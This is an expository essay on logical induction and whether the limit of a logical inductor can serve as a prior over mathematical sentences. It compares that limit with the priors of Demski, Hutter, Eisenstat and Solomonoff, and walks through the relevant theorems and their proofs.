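# Whether the limit of a logical inductor can serve as a good prior over mathematics

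## What the limit is, and what a prior over mathematics would be

A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day as a theorem prover proves more theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea as an account of uncertainty about logical facts, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, and the laws of probability require a sentence to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. An ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A logical inductor has to obey those laws fully only in the limit, as the number of days goes to infinity. Its probabilities converge to P∞, a probability distribution over all the complete and consistent ways of extending the axioms.

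A prior is a probability distribution held before seeing the evidence. For mathematics, the evidence would be axioms. A mathematician with a good prior could update on the axioms of arithmetic or set theory by Bayes' rule and get sensible probabilities for statements those axioms leave undecided. Whether P∞, the limit of a logical inductor, could serve as such a prior depends first on what kind of object it is.

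### Theories and their completions

A theory, Γ, is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which axiomatizes the natural numbers. Some sentences are independent of PA, meaning that PA neither proves nor refutes them. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA, if consistent, cannot prove Con(PA), the sentence expressing PA's own consistency. PA does not refute Con(PA) either, since PA's theorems are true of the natural numbers. A simpler way to get independent sentences is to add symbols b₁, b₂, … to the language, each standing for a whole sentence, and let no axiom mention them. PA then proves neither b₁ nor its negation.

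A consistent completion of Γ, or world, assigns true or false to every sentence of the language without contradicting Γ. The completions are the infinite paths through a tree that takes the sentences in some fixed order and branches into "true" and "false" at each one, except where Γ and the earlier choices already force the answer and only that branch is kept. PA has uncountably many completions. Con(PA) is true in some of them and false in others. Those in which it is false describe number systems with extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers, one of which codes a supposed proof of a contradiction. A probability distribution over completions spreads a total weight of 1 over the paths, and the probability of a sentence is the weight of the paths on which it is true.

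### The market and the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true, and Pₙ(φ) = 0.5 means that on day n anyone may buy or sell such shares at 50 cents. A deductive process supplies the market with logical facts. It is a computable sequence D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ … of finite sets of sentences. For PA, Dₙ could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

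A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, and the strategy for day n must be computable in time polynomial in n. Each strategy determines how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far. Without continuity, there might be no price at which the market clears. For example, suppose a sentence χ is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above, the market can't clear at any price. A continuous strategy that buys χ at low prices and sells it at high ones must make no trade at some price in between.

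A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each assignment of true and false that respects Boolean logic and makes all of Dₙ true, namely what the holdings would be worth minus the cash spent. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, if a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader who buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day until the sentence appears in the deductive process, and gains 50 cents a day from then on.

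A computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor over Γ if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, relative to a deductive process that eventually rules out exactly the assignments that contradict Γ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one, though they call the construction's running time "abysmal".

Arbitrage constrains such a market's prices on independent sentences, even though no proof ever settles the bet. Suppose Con(PA) costs 20 cents and its negation costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Under every truth assignment, exactly one share of each pair pays $1, so the bundle is worth $10 even though nobody will ever learn which half pays. A trader who can repeat the purchase daily exploits the market. This matters a good deal for a prior, because proofs and disproofs already fix the limit's prices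 on all other sentences.

### Why the prices converge

The argument for convergence is that a trader could otherwise keep buying low and selling high. If the price of φ never settles, then for some p and ε > 0 it drops below p − ε infinitely often and rises above p + ε infinitely often. A trader can buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 2ε per cycle. The trader holds no shares after each sale, so these profits don't depend on whether φ is true.

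That sketch needs two repairs, which Garrabrant and colleagues work out in an abridged draft of *Logical Induction* dated 6 August 2016. The strategy as described jumps from buying to not buying, so it is not continuous. It also has no budget: a careless version might buy 10 shares over successive low days, sell them, then buy 100, then 1,000, and its possible losses would have no floor. Let Sₙ be the number of shares the trader holds at the start of day n. The repaired trader's order for that day is

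(1 − Sₙ) · Low(Pₙ(φ)) − Sₙ · High(Pₙ(φ)),

where a negative number means a sale. Low rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the price falls from p − ε/2 to p − ε, and High does the same as the price climbs from p + ε/2 to p + ε. The holdings now always stay between 0 and 1 share. Every purchase costs less than p − ε/2 per share and every sale brings in more than p + ε/2, so under any assignment the trader's net worth is at least

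−p + (ε/2) × (total volume traded so far).

The first term bounds the trader's loss. If the price oscillates forever, the trading volume grows without bound and the trader exploits the market. Such a trader cannot exploit a logical inductor, so the price of every sentence φ converges to a limit P∞(φ).

A similar argument shows that P∞ is coherent. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that probabilities on sentences amount to a distribution over the completions of Γ if they meet three conditions: theorems get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and whenever Γ proves that φ and ψ cannot both be true, the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the two. Suppose P∞ violated one of these conditions by ε. A trader could wait until the prices had nearly converged and the relevant theorem had appeared, then buy the underpriced side and sell the overpriced one, earning about ε every day without risk. A logical inductor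 cannot be exploited this way, so P∞ is a probability distribution over the consistent completions of Γ. Abram Demski had published an earlier computable procedure with a coherent limit in 2012.

### What the limit is uncertain about

Over PA, P∞ gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. It is uncertain only about independent sentences such as Con(PA), which get probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor may for a very long time assign about 10 percent probability to the claim that some digit of π, too far out for anyone to compute, is 7. But PA settles every digit, so in the limit that probability is 0 or 1.

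The candidate prior, P∞, is reached only in the limit of the computation, whereas the finite-stage prices Pₙ model a reasoner who has not yet found the proofs. Most of what makes logical inductors attractive concerns these finite-stage prices. For instance, if some quick program writes out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. P∞ records only the values that prices converge to, not how quickly they do so. The first day's prices, P₁, cannot serve as the prior, even though the word suggests the start of an inquiry, because the logical induction criterion does not constrain them. Garrabrant and colleagues show that one can replace the prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary values and still have a logical inductor.

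P∞ over PA also has PA built into it. It is closer to a posterior, the state of someone who has accepted arithmetic and drawn every consequence. A prior over theories has to start from the empty theory, with no mathematical axioms, and take in axioms by conditioning:

P∞(φ | ψ) = P∞(φ ∧ ψ) / P∞(ψ).

Conditioning on PA's axioms would give a distribution for arithmetic, and conditioning on those of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, would give one for sets. Both theories have infinitely many axioms. If a prior gave each axiom an independent probability of 1/2, the first n would all hold with probability (1/2)ⁿ, so the whole theory would have probability 0 and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. P∞ avoids this problem because it gives positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list. Conditioning the daily prices also works. If the prices of day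 n are conditioned on the first n axioms of PA, the resulting sequence is a logical inductor over PA.

Even over the empty theory, P∞ does not represent the uncertainty of a reasoner with limited time. Let φ be a theorem of PA with an enormous proof from axioms α₁, …, αₖ, including the laws of logic. Before conditioning, P∞ may assign intermediate probabilities to the axioms and to φ. But it assigns probability 1 to the implication (α₁ ∧ … ∧ αₖ) → φ, while someone who has not found the proof does not.

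### Universal inductors

Conditioning an ordinary logical inductor at a finite stage is awkward because its prices may not be coherent yet. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a market that on day 17 prices φ ∧ ψ at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, which would make the conditional probability of φ given ψ 1,200%. They cap such values at 1. Garrabrant later proposed a cleaner object for conditioning, the universal inductor, which is a computable sequence of probability distributions on infinite bit strings. If we read "the nth bit is a 1" as the nth atomic sentence of a language with no axioms, the prices that the distributions induce on Boolean combinations of these atoms must form a logical inductor over the empty theory. Because these prices come from probability distributions, they are coherent every day, not just in the limit.

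The post *What are universal inductors again* shows how to construct a universal inductor. On day n, f(n) is the position of the most distant bit that any trader has mentioned. The day's prices are a distribution over the 2^f(n) strings of that length, with every later bit provisionally treated as a fair coin toss. To find these prices, one uses a map that shifts a candidate distribution by the traders' combined orders at those prices, then moves to the nearest point that is again a distribution. This map is continuous, so it has a fixed point. The post then proves that at such a fixed point the orders either cancel out or amount to selling shares priced at zero, which earns nothing under any assignment. To obtain a logical inductor over PA, one pairs bits with sentences by some efficient code, conditions on the bits for the theorems proved so far, and reads off the probabilities of the remaining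 sentences. The same universal inductor works for ZFC or second-order arithmetic if one conditions on the theorems of that theory instead.

Garrabrant wanted universal inductors for decision theory. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent picks the policy that looks best from its prior and sticks to it whatever it observes, rather than revising its beliefs and then picking the best act. Garrabrant hoped for an agent that would treat mathematical facts the same way, judging policies by the beliefs it held before learning those facts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment, still lists this "logical updatelessness" among the open problems. Such an agent would keep using its prior to judge policies, so a badly chosen prior would do lasting damage.

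The subject's founding papers do not address whether P∞ is a good prior. The full version of *Logical Induction* ends with four open problems: directing the reasoning toward claims that matter for a decision, giving sensible answers about what would follow if a proved theorem were false, letting old evidence support a newly invented theory, and reasoning efficiently. The August draft raises only the false-theorem problem and performance in practice. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) come closest by asking what else can be said about the limiting beliefs, but they answer with properties that every limit shares. The question grew out of those results and out of follow-up posts in which Garrabrant asked whether the limits of any two universal inductors dominate each other, meaning that each limit gives every sentence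 at least some fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it.

### Why "uniform" does not settle the matter

People were looking for a mathematician's prior before logical inductors existed. An obvious first idea is to treat all completions alike, and this works for the unused symbols b₁, b₂, …. The fair-coin measure assigns each symbol a truth value by an independent fair coin toss, so every pattern of truth values for the first n symbols has probability (1/2)ⁿ.

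A rich language offers no such clean list. One could go through all its sentences in some order, toss a coin for each sentence that the theory and the earlier tosses leave open, and call the result uniform. But the result depends on the order. Let φ and ψ be two sentences with no logical connection, and settle them first in one order and then in another:

| φ | ψ | Toss for φ, then ψ | Toss for φ ∧ ψ, then φ, then ψ |
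|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| true | false | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| false | true | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| false | false | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Although both procedures toss only fair coins, the conjunction φ ∧ ψ has probability 1/4 under the first order and 1/2 under the second. The second order also raises the probability of φ to 3/4 and that of ψ to 5/8, so a sentence's probability depends on its place in the order.

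Starting with the simple sentences and flipping a separate fair coin for each would give probability 0 to the ordinary laws of "there is" and "for all", even before any axiom about numbers is considered. In arithmetic, the simple sentences would be what logicians call prime sentences, those that are not Boolean combinations of others, and they include quantified sentences such as "there is an x with A(x)". Prime sentences are not independent of one another, since A(0) implies that there is an x with A(x). Separate fair coins would make that implication true with probability only 3/4, because it fails whenever A(0) comes up true and the existence claim false. Infinitely many such implications have no prime sentence in common, and the probability that the first n all hold is (3/4)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

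## Priors over complete theories from Demski, Hutter and others

In December 2013, participants in a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, tried to work out what properties a prior would need to be better than coin tossing. Jeremy Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (2013) lists the four they settled on.

Hahn imagines a mathematician who keeps only a limited set S of sentences in mind. The prior should be computable from S, and the result of conditioning on a new axiom should be quick to approximate. As S grows toward the whole language, the probabilities should approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which sentences were added to S. Any sentence of length ℓ that logic does not rule out should get probability at least 2^(−ℓ), so that no short sentence starts with a negligible probability.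 After learning that 90 percent of the sentences φ(0), …, φ(N) are true, the mathematician should give each particular φ(c) a probability of about 0.9, unless logic requires otherwise. Most of the discussion was about this last property, which Hahn calls "both subtle and difficult to formalize".

### Demski's random theories

The workshop's starting point was a prior from Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, which builds a theory out of random sentences. In Hahn's version, the process runs as follows:

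1. Draw a sentence at random, with probability proportional to 2^(−length).
2. Discard it if the sentences kept so far contradict it or already imply it. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat, forever if need be.

The prior probability of φ is the chance that the kept sentences eventually imply φ. Demski's original process discards only sentences that contradict those already kept, so it also keeps sentences that the earlier ones imply. With the same weights, the two versions give the same probabilities, because keeping an implied sentence doesn't change which sentences can be kept later.

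Every run ends in a complete theory, because the process eventually draws each sentence or its negation unless earlier draws have already decided it. A theorem of logic contradicts nothing, so it has probability 1. The probabilities are therefore coherent. They also meet the length requirement, since any consistent φ may be drawn first. The order of the sentences is random, so nobody has to choose it, although short sentences tend to come early.

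Theories with infinitely many axioms, such as PA, can also get positive probability. Demski's language has unlimited spare predicate symbols, which let a single sentence imply all of PA's axioms. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a later series of posts, describes a variant that draws computer programs instead of sentences, so a single draw can add a program that lists infinitely many axioms.

Step 2 is difficult because no program can tell in general whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski approximates the prior by sampling. The program builds a random theory one sentence at a time. After adding each sentence, it searches for a contradiction for time t and removes the sentence if it finds one. When the theory contains φ or its negation, the program records which, raises t and starts again. The share of samples containing φ converges to the prior probability of φ, but there is no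 computable bound on how long that takes. Hahn judges that Demski's prior has the stable limit and the length bound, but sees no way to condition it quickly.

### Nine true out of ten

Paul Christiano, another workshop participant, pointed out that Demski's prior also seems to mishandle statistics. Suppose we learn that exactly nine of ten logically unrelated atomic sentences are true. If the process treats this as a constraint and goes through the atoms in a fixed order, it tosses a fair coin for the first. If that atom comes up false, the other nine must be true. If it comes up true, the process tosses for the second, and so on. The first atom is then true with probability 1/2, the second with probability 3/4, the third with probability 7/8 and the tenth with probability 511/512, whereas symmetry suggests 9/10 for each.

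Hahn's example has 10^100 atoms, 90 percent of them true. The process tosses a fair coin for each atom until 10 percent of all the atoms are false, which takes about 2 × 10^99 tosses, and must then make all the rest true. It tends to reach atoms with short descriptions early, so their probabilities stay near 1/2. One such atom is φ(c), where c is the last hundred digits of the whole part of 7^7^7^7 · π. A typical hundred-digit number has no description that short. The prior would therefore make exceptions to the trend more likely among easily described numbers, for no mathematical reason.

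A reader of the note objected online that this is not how conditioning works. Bayes' rule starts with the probabilities from before the fact was known and removes the outcomes that violate it. Beforehand, all 1,024 patterns of truth values for the ten atoms are equally likely. Only the ten patterns with exactly one false atom remain, so each atom is true with probability 9/10.

That settles the case if the ten atoms are all there is. But Demski's process draws from the whole language, which includes the statistical sentence itself. Call it q, for "exactly nine of the ten are true", and give q and its negation equal weight. As a simplified test, suppose that one of the two comes up before any of the atoms in a tenth of all runs, and after all of them in the rest. In the early runs, q comes out true half the time. In the late runs, the coins happen to satisfy q only 10 times in 1,024. The weight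 of the runs that survive conditioning on q is

early: 1/10 × 1/2 = 0.05

late: 9/10 × 10/1,024 ≈ 0.0088.

About 85 percent of the surviving weight belongs to runs in which q was a constraint from the start, and in those runs Christiano's lopsided figures are correct:

| | 1st atom | 2nd atom | 3rd atom | 10th atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q always drawn before the atoms | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
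| q always drawn after the atoms | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mixture of the two, conditioned on q | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

With 10^100 atoms the imbalance is far greater, because fair coin flips almost never make 90 percent of them true. So correct conditioning alone does not answer the objection.

A better defence is that the process can also draw sentences that explain the statistic. "φ(n) is true unless 10 divides n" is short, makes exactly 90 percent of the atoms true, and probably outweighs any run of coin tosses. The hard case is a sequence with no short rule, such as the record of a noisy process that comes up true 90 percent of the time. Short theories can still help a little. If φ(n) holds exactly when at least one of two coin-like predicates holds, its probability is 3/4, and more elaborate combinations come closer to 0.9. But nobody in the exchange showed that the easily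 described atoms would get 0.9 rather than something closer to 1/2.

Hahn thought the most promising repair was to change the evidence from "90 percent of the φ(i) are true" to "a φ(i) drawn at random by length is true with probability 90 percent". This requires adding symbols to the language that refer to the prior's own weights. Christiano suggested looking instead for the coherent distribution that maximizes a quantity resembling entropy. Hahn presented both as ideas for further work.

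### Hutter's prior and the confirmation of laws

Demski also concedes that his prior never becomes certain of a general law, however many instances it is updated on. Let B(n) mean that raven number n is black, and consider the sentence "some class contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, B holds throughout the class, and B fails somewhere outside it". This sentence is consistent and implies B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on. But it also implies that the law "for all x, B(x)" is false, because of an exception beyond all the ordinary numbers. Since the process may draw this sentence first, the probability of an exception never falls below the sentence's weight.

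The fair-coin measure does much worse. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, show that if each raven's colour is a separate fair toss, then even after a long run of black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is still 1/2. The law that all ravens are black has probability 0 from the start, and no evidence can raise it.

They wanted a prior that agrees with deductive logic, learns by Bayes' rule and can confirm such laws. They work in higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individual things, and they impose two conditions. The Gaifman condition requires that

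P(for all x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₙ)) as n → ∞,

where t₁, t₂, … are all the expressions in the language that name something of the relevant kind. This is the requirement behind what Garrabrant and colleagues call Gaifman inductivity. It leaves no weight for worlds in which a law holds of everything with a name and fails only for something nameless. Hutter and colleagues call the remaining worlds separating, since any two different functions in such a world differ at some argument that has a name. Their other condition, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in at least one separating world.

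Together these conditions are necessary and sufficient for confirming every law that could hold in a separating world. The law implies each of its instances, so by Bayes' rule

P(law | first n instances) = P(law) / P(first n instances).

The Gaifman condition makes the denominator shrink to P(law), and the Cournot condition keeps P(law) above zero, so the ratio tends to 1.

To show that such a prior exists, Hutter and colleagues list all the sentences χ₁, χ₂, … that are true in some separating world. For each χᵢ, they choose a separating world where it is true and give that world weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen worlds where it is true. In the raven case, at least one chosen world has only black ravens. Every other chosen world has a non-black raven with a definite number. Observing that raven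 eventually eliminates the world, leaving only the weight on worlds where the law holds.

The construction does not specify how to order the sentences or which world to choose for each. A law in millionth place is guaranteed a weight of only about 10^(−12), so it may need a great deal of evidence before it becomes likely. The construction is also uncomputable, because no algorithm decides which sentences are true in a separating world. Hutter and colleagues leave practical approximation as an open problem.

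Conditioning the prior on the axioms of arithmetic makes the obstacle clearer. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, is true. The axioms then prove each instance, so the Gaifman condition gives the conjecture probability 1. The same reasoning extends to sentences with more quantifiers, because a true "there is" sentence follows from one true instance, and a true "for all" sentence gets probability 1 once all its instances do. The conditioned prior therefore gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, including Con(PA). Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of arithmetic's truths, but a formula can define anything limit-computable. So no computable sequence of guesses converges to this prior.

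Whether that disqualifies Hutter's prior depends on what the prior is for. It describes ideal inductive reasoning by someone who could settle every question about the natural numbers. It doesn't help a mathematician decide how much to believe a sentence of arithmetic that PA neither proves nor refutes, because it assigns every such sentence probability 0 or 1.

### The Sawin–Demski theorem

A natural compromise is to ask for certainty only about the simplest laws, the Π₁ sentences. A Π₁ sentence is a claim that every number passes some test that a computer can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture is one, and so is the claim that a given list of axioms is consistent. A prior that became certain of every true Π₁ sentence would therefore become certain of the consistency of every consistent list of axioms, which is attractive in view of Gödel's theorem.

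At a workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Demski found that the compromise has a serious drawback for Π₂ sentences, which say that for every x there is a y such that x and y together pass a computable test. "This program halts on every input" is an example. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they proved that if a computably approximable distribution has some plausible coherence properties and converges on the true Π₁ sentences, it must give arbitrarily low probability to some short, true Π₂ sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues restate the theorem to say that no belief state with a computable approximation can be at once non-dogmatic, Gaifman inductive and even weakly coherent. A belief state is non-dogmatic if it gives no sentence probability 0 without a disproof.

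Suppose computable approximations P₁, P₂, … converge to a coherent P that gives every true Π₁ sentence probability 1. A true sentence of the form "there is an x such that for all y, R(x, y)" follows from a true Π₁ sentence about one particular x, so it also has probability 1. The negation of a false Π₂ sentence is a true sentence of this form, so every false Π₂ sentence has probability 0.

Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences now yields a sentence G equivalent to

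"for all k and m there is an n > m such that Pₙ(G) < 1/k".

G is a Π₂ sentence. Because the approximations converge, G is true exactly when P(G) = 0. If G were false, P(G) would be 0, because P assigns probability 0 to every false Π₂ sentence. But then G would be true, which is a contradiction. So G is true, and P(G) = 0.

No correct proof can refute G, so P is dogmatic in giving it probability 0, and conditioning on evidence of positive probability cannot raise that probability. P must also give probability 0 to infinitely many true sentences of a less contrived form, "program p halts on every input". If there were only finitely many such sentences, a formula of the form "there is … such that for all …" would define the always-halting programs, apart from finitely many exceptions, which computability theory rules out.

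Demski's prior avoids such errors because it never becomes certain of unproved laws, and Hutter's because it has no computable approximation. P∞, like any limit of computable prices, does have a computable approximation, so it can avoid these errors only by remaining uncertain of unproved laws.

### Eisenstat's prior and the order of proofs

The theorem concerns the limit. A mathematician with a computable prior must also approach that limit by conditioning on theorems as they are proved, and whoever chooses which theorems to announce first can manipulate the mathematician's beliefs. Demski calls this trolling. His 2018 post *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains that the manipulator can drive the mathematician's belief in a sentence arbitrarily far up or down, as many times as desired, while announcing only truths.

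The manipulator shifts the probability of an undecided sentence φ by announcing some theorems and withholding others. Suppose φ has probability 1/2. The manipulator looks for a theorem ψ for which P(ψ | φ) is at most 1/2. Such a theorem always exists, because otherwise the prior conditioned on φ would give more than 1/2 to every theorem and less than 1/2 to every refutable sentence. A computer could then use it to separate the two, which is impossible for a theory such as PA. The manipulator announces the theorem φ → ψ, but not ψ itself. Conditioning on φ → ψ removes the cases in which φ is true and ψ is false, but none in which φ is false, so the odds on φ fall by at least half. Ten such announcements reduce the odds from 1:1 to 1:1,024 or less, and announcing theorems of the form ¬φ → ψ can raise them again.

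Sam Eisenstat's prior modifies Demski's random process. The modified process discards a sentence only if it conflicts with earlier ones by the rules of "and", "or" and "not". A computer can check this with a truth table, so it can calculate the probabilities to any desired accuracy in finite time. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* points out that sampling from Demski's own prior would need an oracle for the halting problem.

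Eisenstat's more important change is to treat the random sequence as a model of the announcements themselves. On hearing a theorem, the mathematician conditions on "the nth announcement was φ → ψ", and not merely on "φ → ψ is true". The new probability of φ is the chance that the process, continued from exactly the sentences announced so far, eventually draws φ. As long as φ remains open, the next draw may be φ itself or its negation. If μ is the weight with which the process draws each sentence, then

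μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(¬φ),

whatever the announcements have been. If both weights are 1/1,000, nobody can push φ below 0.1 percent without a disproof, whereas the ten implications above would take an ordinary conditioner below that level.

These bounds alone would let the probability of φ swing endlessly between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, but a further argument rules this out. Some finite set of sentences includes φ and carries nearly all the drawing weight, so the process will almost certainly settle φ before it draws anything outside the set. Only finitely many patterns of truth values are possible within the set, so after some day the announcements rule out no more of them, and the probability of φ hardly moves. The limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If these include every theorem of PA, the limit is a distribution over PA's consistent completions.

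Under Eisenstat's prior, the mathematician wrongly expects announcements to arrive like random draws and eventually settle every sentence. A theorem prover for PA, for example, will never settle Con(PA). The probabilities still converge, but their limits depend on the weights μ, which someone has to choose.

The lower bound that defeats the manipulator also prevents certainty about general laws. The probability of "Some raven is not black" stays at or above that sentence's weight unless an announcement refutes it, so a record of black ravens, however long, cannot raise the probability of "All ravens are black" to 1.

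## What is proved of every limit distribution

Demski and Eisenstat guarantee each consistent sentence a minimum probability by using a random process that may draw it first. The definition of a logical inductor doesn't assign weights to sentences, but it still implies minimum probabilities. If the price of an undecided sentence falls too low, some trader can buy enough shares to make the possible gain unbounded.

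### Why no open sentence falls to 0

Suppose Γ does not refute φ, and suppose the price of φ nevertheless sinks toward 0. A trader with one dollar buys one share when the price is at most 1/2, another when it is at most 1/4, another at 1/8, and so on. The total cost is at most

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

Since Γ never refutes φ, every day some truth assignment that agrees with the deductive process makes φ true. Under that assignment, k shares are worth k dollars, so the trader is ahead by at least k − 1. If the price goes to 0, k grows without bound while the trader's possible loss stays at one dollar, and the trader exploits the market. So P∞(φ) is above 0. The same argument for ¬φ shows that P∞(φ) is below 1 unless Γ proves φ. P∞ is therefore non-dogmatic, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove.

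If φ is independent of Γ, no proof ever settles the bet, so the trader may never collect anything. Its gain exists only in some of the worlds that remain possible. The definition of exploitation still counts such gains, which causes a problem for P∞ later on.

A prior almost has to be non-dogmatic, because Bayes' rule can never move a probability away from 0 or 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the corresponding advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

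### Whole theories

Non-dogmatism deals with one sentence at a time, so it allows the axioms in an infinite list to have probability 0 together. A stronger theorem, uniform non-dogmatism, rules this out. If a computer can list the sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, and all of them together are consistent with Γ, then there is one ε > 0 such that P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε for every n. For example, let φₙ be the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC, written with a membership symbol about which Γ has no axioms. If ZFC is consistent, P∞ gives all its axioms together probability at least ε.

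The proof uses a family of traders. Trader k watches the list and buys up to k + 1 shares in total, only in listed sentences that cost less than 1/(k + 1), so it spends at most a dollar. All the listed sentences are true in some world, where each share pays a dollar, so a trader that completes its purchases has a net gain of at least k dollars there. If no ε worked, every trader would eventually complete its purchases. One trader could then copy trader 4 at half scale, trader 16 at a quarter, trader 64 at an eighth, and so on. The copies could lose at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in total, but they could gain at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, with no upper bound.

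The theorem also applies to false or unreasonable theories. If ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC plus the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", so P∞ gives that theory positive probability.

### The Occam bound

How low can the probability of a single sentence go? Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for each logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that every sentence φ that Γ does not refute satisfies

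P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

The prefix complexity κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ on a fixed universal computer, where no program may be the beginning of another. That restriction makes 2^(−κ(φ)) add up to at most 1 over all sentences, so a trader can use these values as budgets. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of φ at prices below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1), spending at most 2^(−κ(φ)) on φ and at most a dollar in total. No program computes κ, but a trader can approach 2^(−κ(φ)) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer.

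A bound based on complexity guarantees more probability to long but regular sentences than one based on length. The sentence "b₁, b₂, …, b₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ are all true" runs to millions of symbols when written out in full, but a short program can print it. A patternless assignment of truth values to the same symbols typically needs a program of about a million bits. The minimum probability of 2^(−length) that Hahn's workshop asked for would be equally negligible for both sentences.

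The bound's weakness is that its proof, which is by contradiction, gives no value for the constant C. If C were 2^(−1,000), a sentence with a 100-bit program could have a probability as low as 2^(−1,100), and no realistic amount of evidence would make it credible. Switching to a different universal computer changes κ by at most a fixed amount, which C absorbs. For any finite list of sentences, the bound therefore adds nothing to non-dogmatism, since a small enough C fits any positive probabilities. It adds something only for infinite families of sentences, where it limits how fast the probabilities can shrink.

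### No limit is the fair-coin measure

One infinite family of sentences shows that every P∞ differs from the fair-coin measure. If the unused symbols b₁, b₂, … are read as bits and zₙ is the sentence "the first n bits are all 0", then zₙ has probability 2^(−n) under the fair-coin measure. A computer can list z₁, z₂, …, and they are all true in a world where every bit is 0, so by uniform non-dogmatism P∞(zₙ) stays above a fixed ε > 0 for all n. The two distributions therefore disagree once 2^(−n) drops below ε.

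The Occam bound would also separate them, though less sharply. A program for zₙ needs little more than n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, so the bound shrinks somewhat faster than 1/n instead of staying above a fixed ε.

By the same argument, P∞ gives positive probability to every infinite sequence that a program can print, such as the binary digits of π. This differs from the fair-coin measure, which gives every individual sequence probability 0. A limit can still match fair coins on any finite number of sentences.

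This disagreement is what allows P∞ to learn. Consider a simple stand-in for P∞ that puts weight 0.001 on the all-zero sequence and distributes the rest by fair coins:

| Zeros seen so far | Fair-coin probability of that run | Stand-in's probability of that run | Stand-in's probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.516 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00198 | 0.753 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.00100 | 0.9995 |

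Under the fair-coin measure, every entry in the last column would be 0.5. For an actual P∞, the probability of another zero also tends to 1, because P∞(zₙ) decreases to a positive limit and so the ratio of successive terms approaches 1.

### Solomonoff's prior and the completions of PA

Patterns in data are usually more complicated than a run of zeros. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general-purpose prior for them, called the universal semimeasure. It assigns each bit string σ the probability M(σ) that a universal computer's output begins with σ when its program is generated by fair coin tosses. M is not quite a probability distribution, because the computer may print σ and then nothing more, so M(σ0) + M(σ1) can be less than M(σ).

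Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every P∞ dominates M. For some C > 0 and all finite strings σ,

P∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ),

where P∞(σ) is the probability that the bits b₁, b₂, … begin with σ. Their traders buy "the bits begin with σ" whenever it costs less than a fraction 1/(2(k + 1)) of the best current estimate of M(σ). Each dollar spent this way buys shares that pay at least 2(k + 1) dollars on average, if M supplies the weights for the average. Some world must pay at least as much as the average, and the usual contradiction follows.

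M in turn dominates every computable distribution μ, so P∞ does as well. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ P∞(σ) ≤ −log₂ μ(σ) + c,

where c depends on μ but not on the data. The quantity −log₂ P(σ) is a standard penalty for a forecaster who gave probability P(σ) to what actually happened. Suppose the bits come from a coin that lands 1 nine times in ten. A forecaster who knows this pays about 0.47 bits of penalty per toss on average, and the fair-coin measure pays 1. After 1,000 tosses the fair-coin measure is about 530 bits behind, whereas P∞ never falls behind by more than c.

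This partly meets the workshop's demand about statistics. P∞ can learn a 90 percent rate by conditioning on the atoms one after another. But in Christiano's difficult case, the mathematician hears only that 90 percent of the atoms are true, and domination doesn't determine what probabilities P∞ assigns then.

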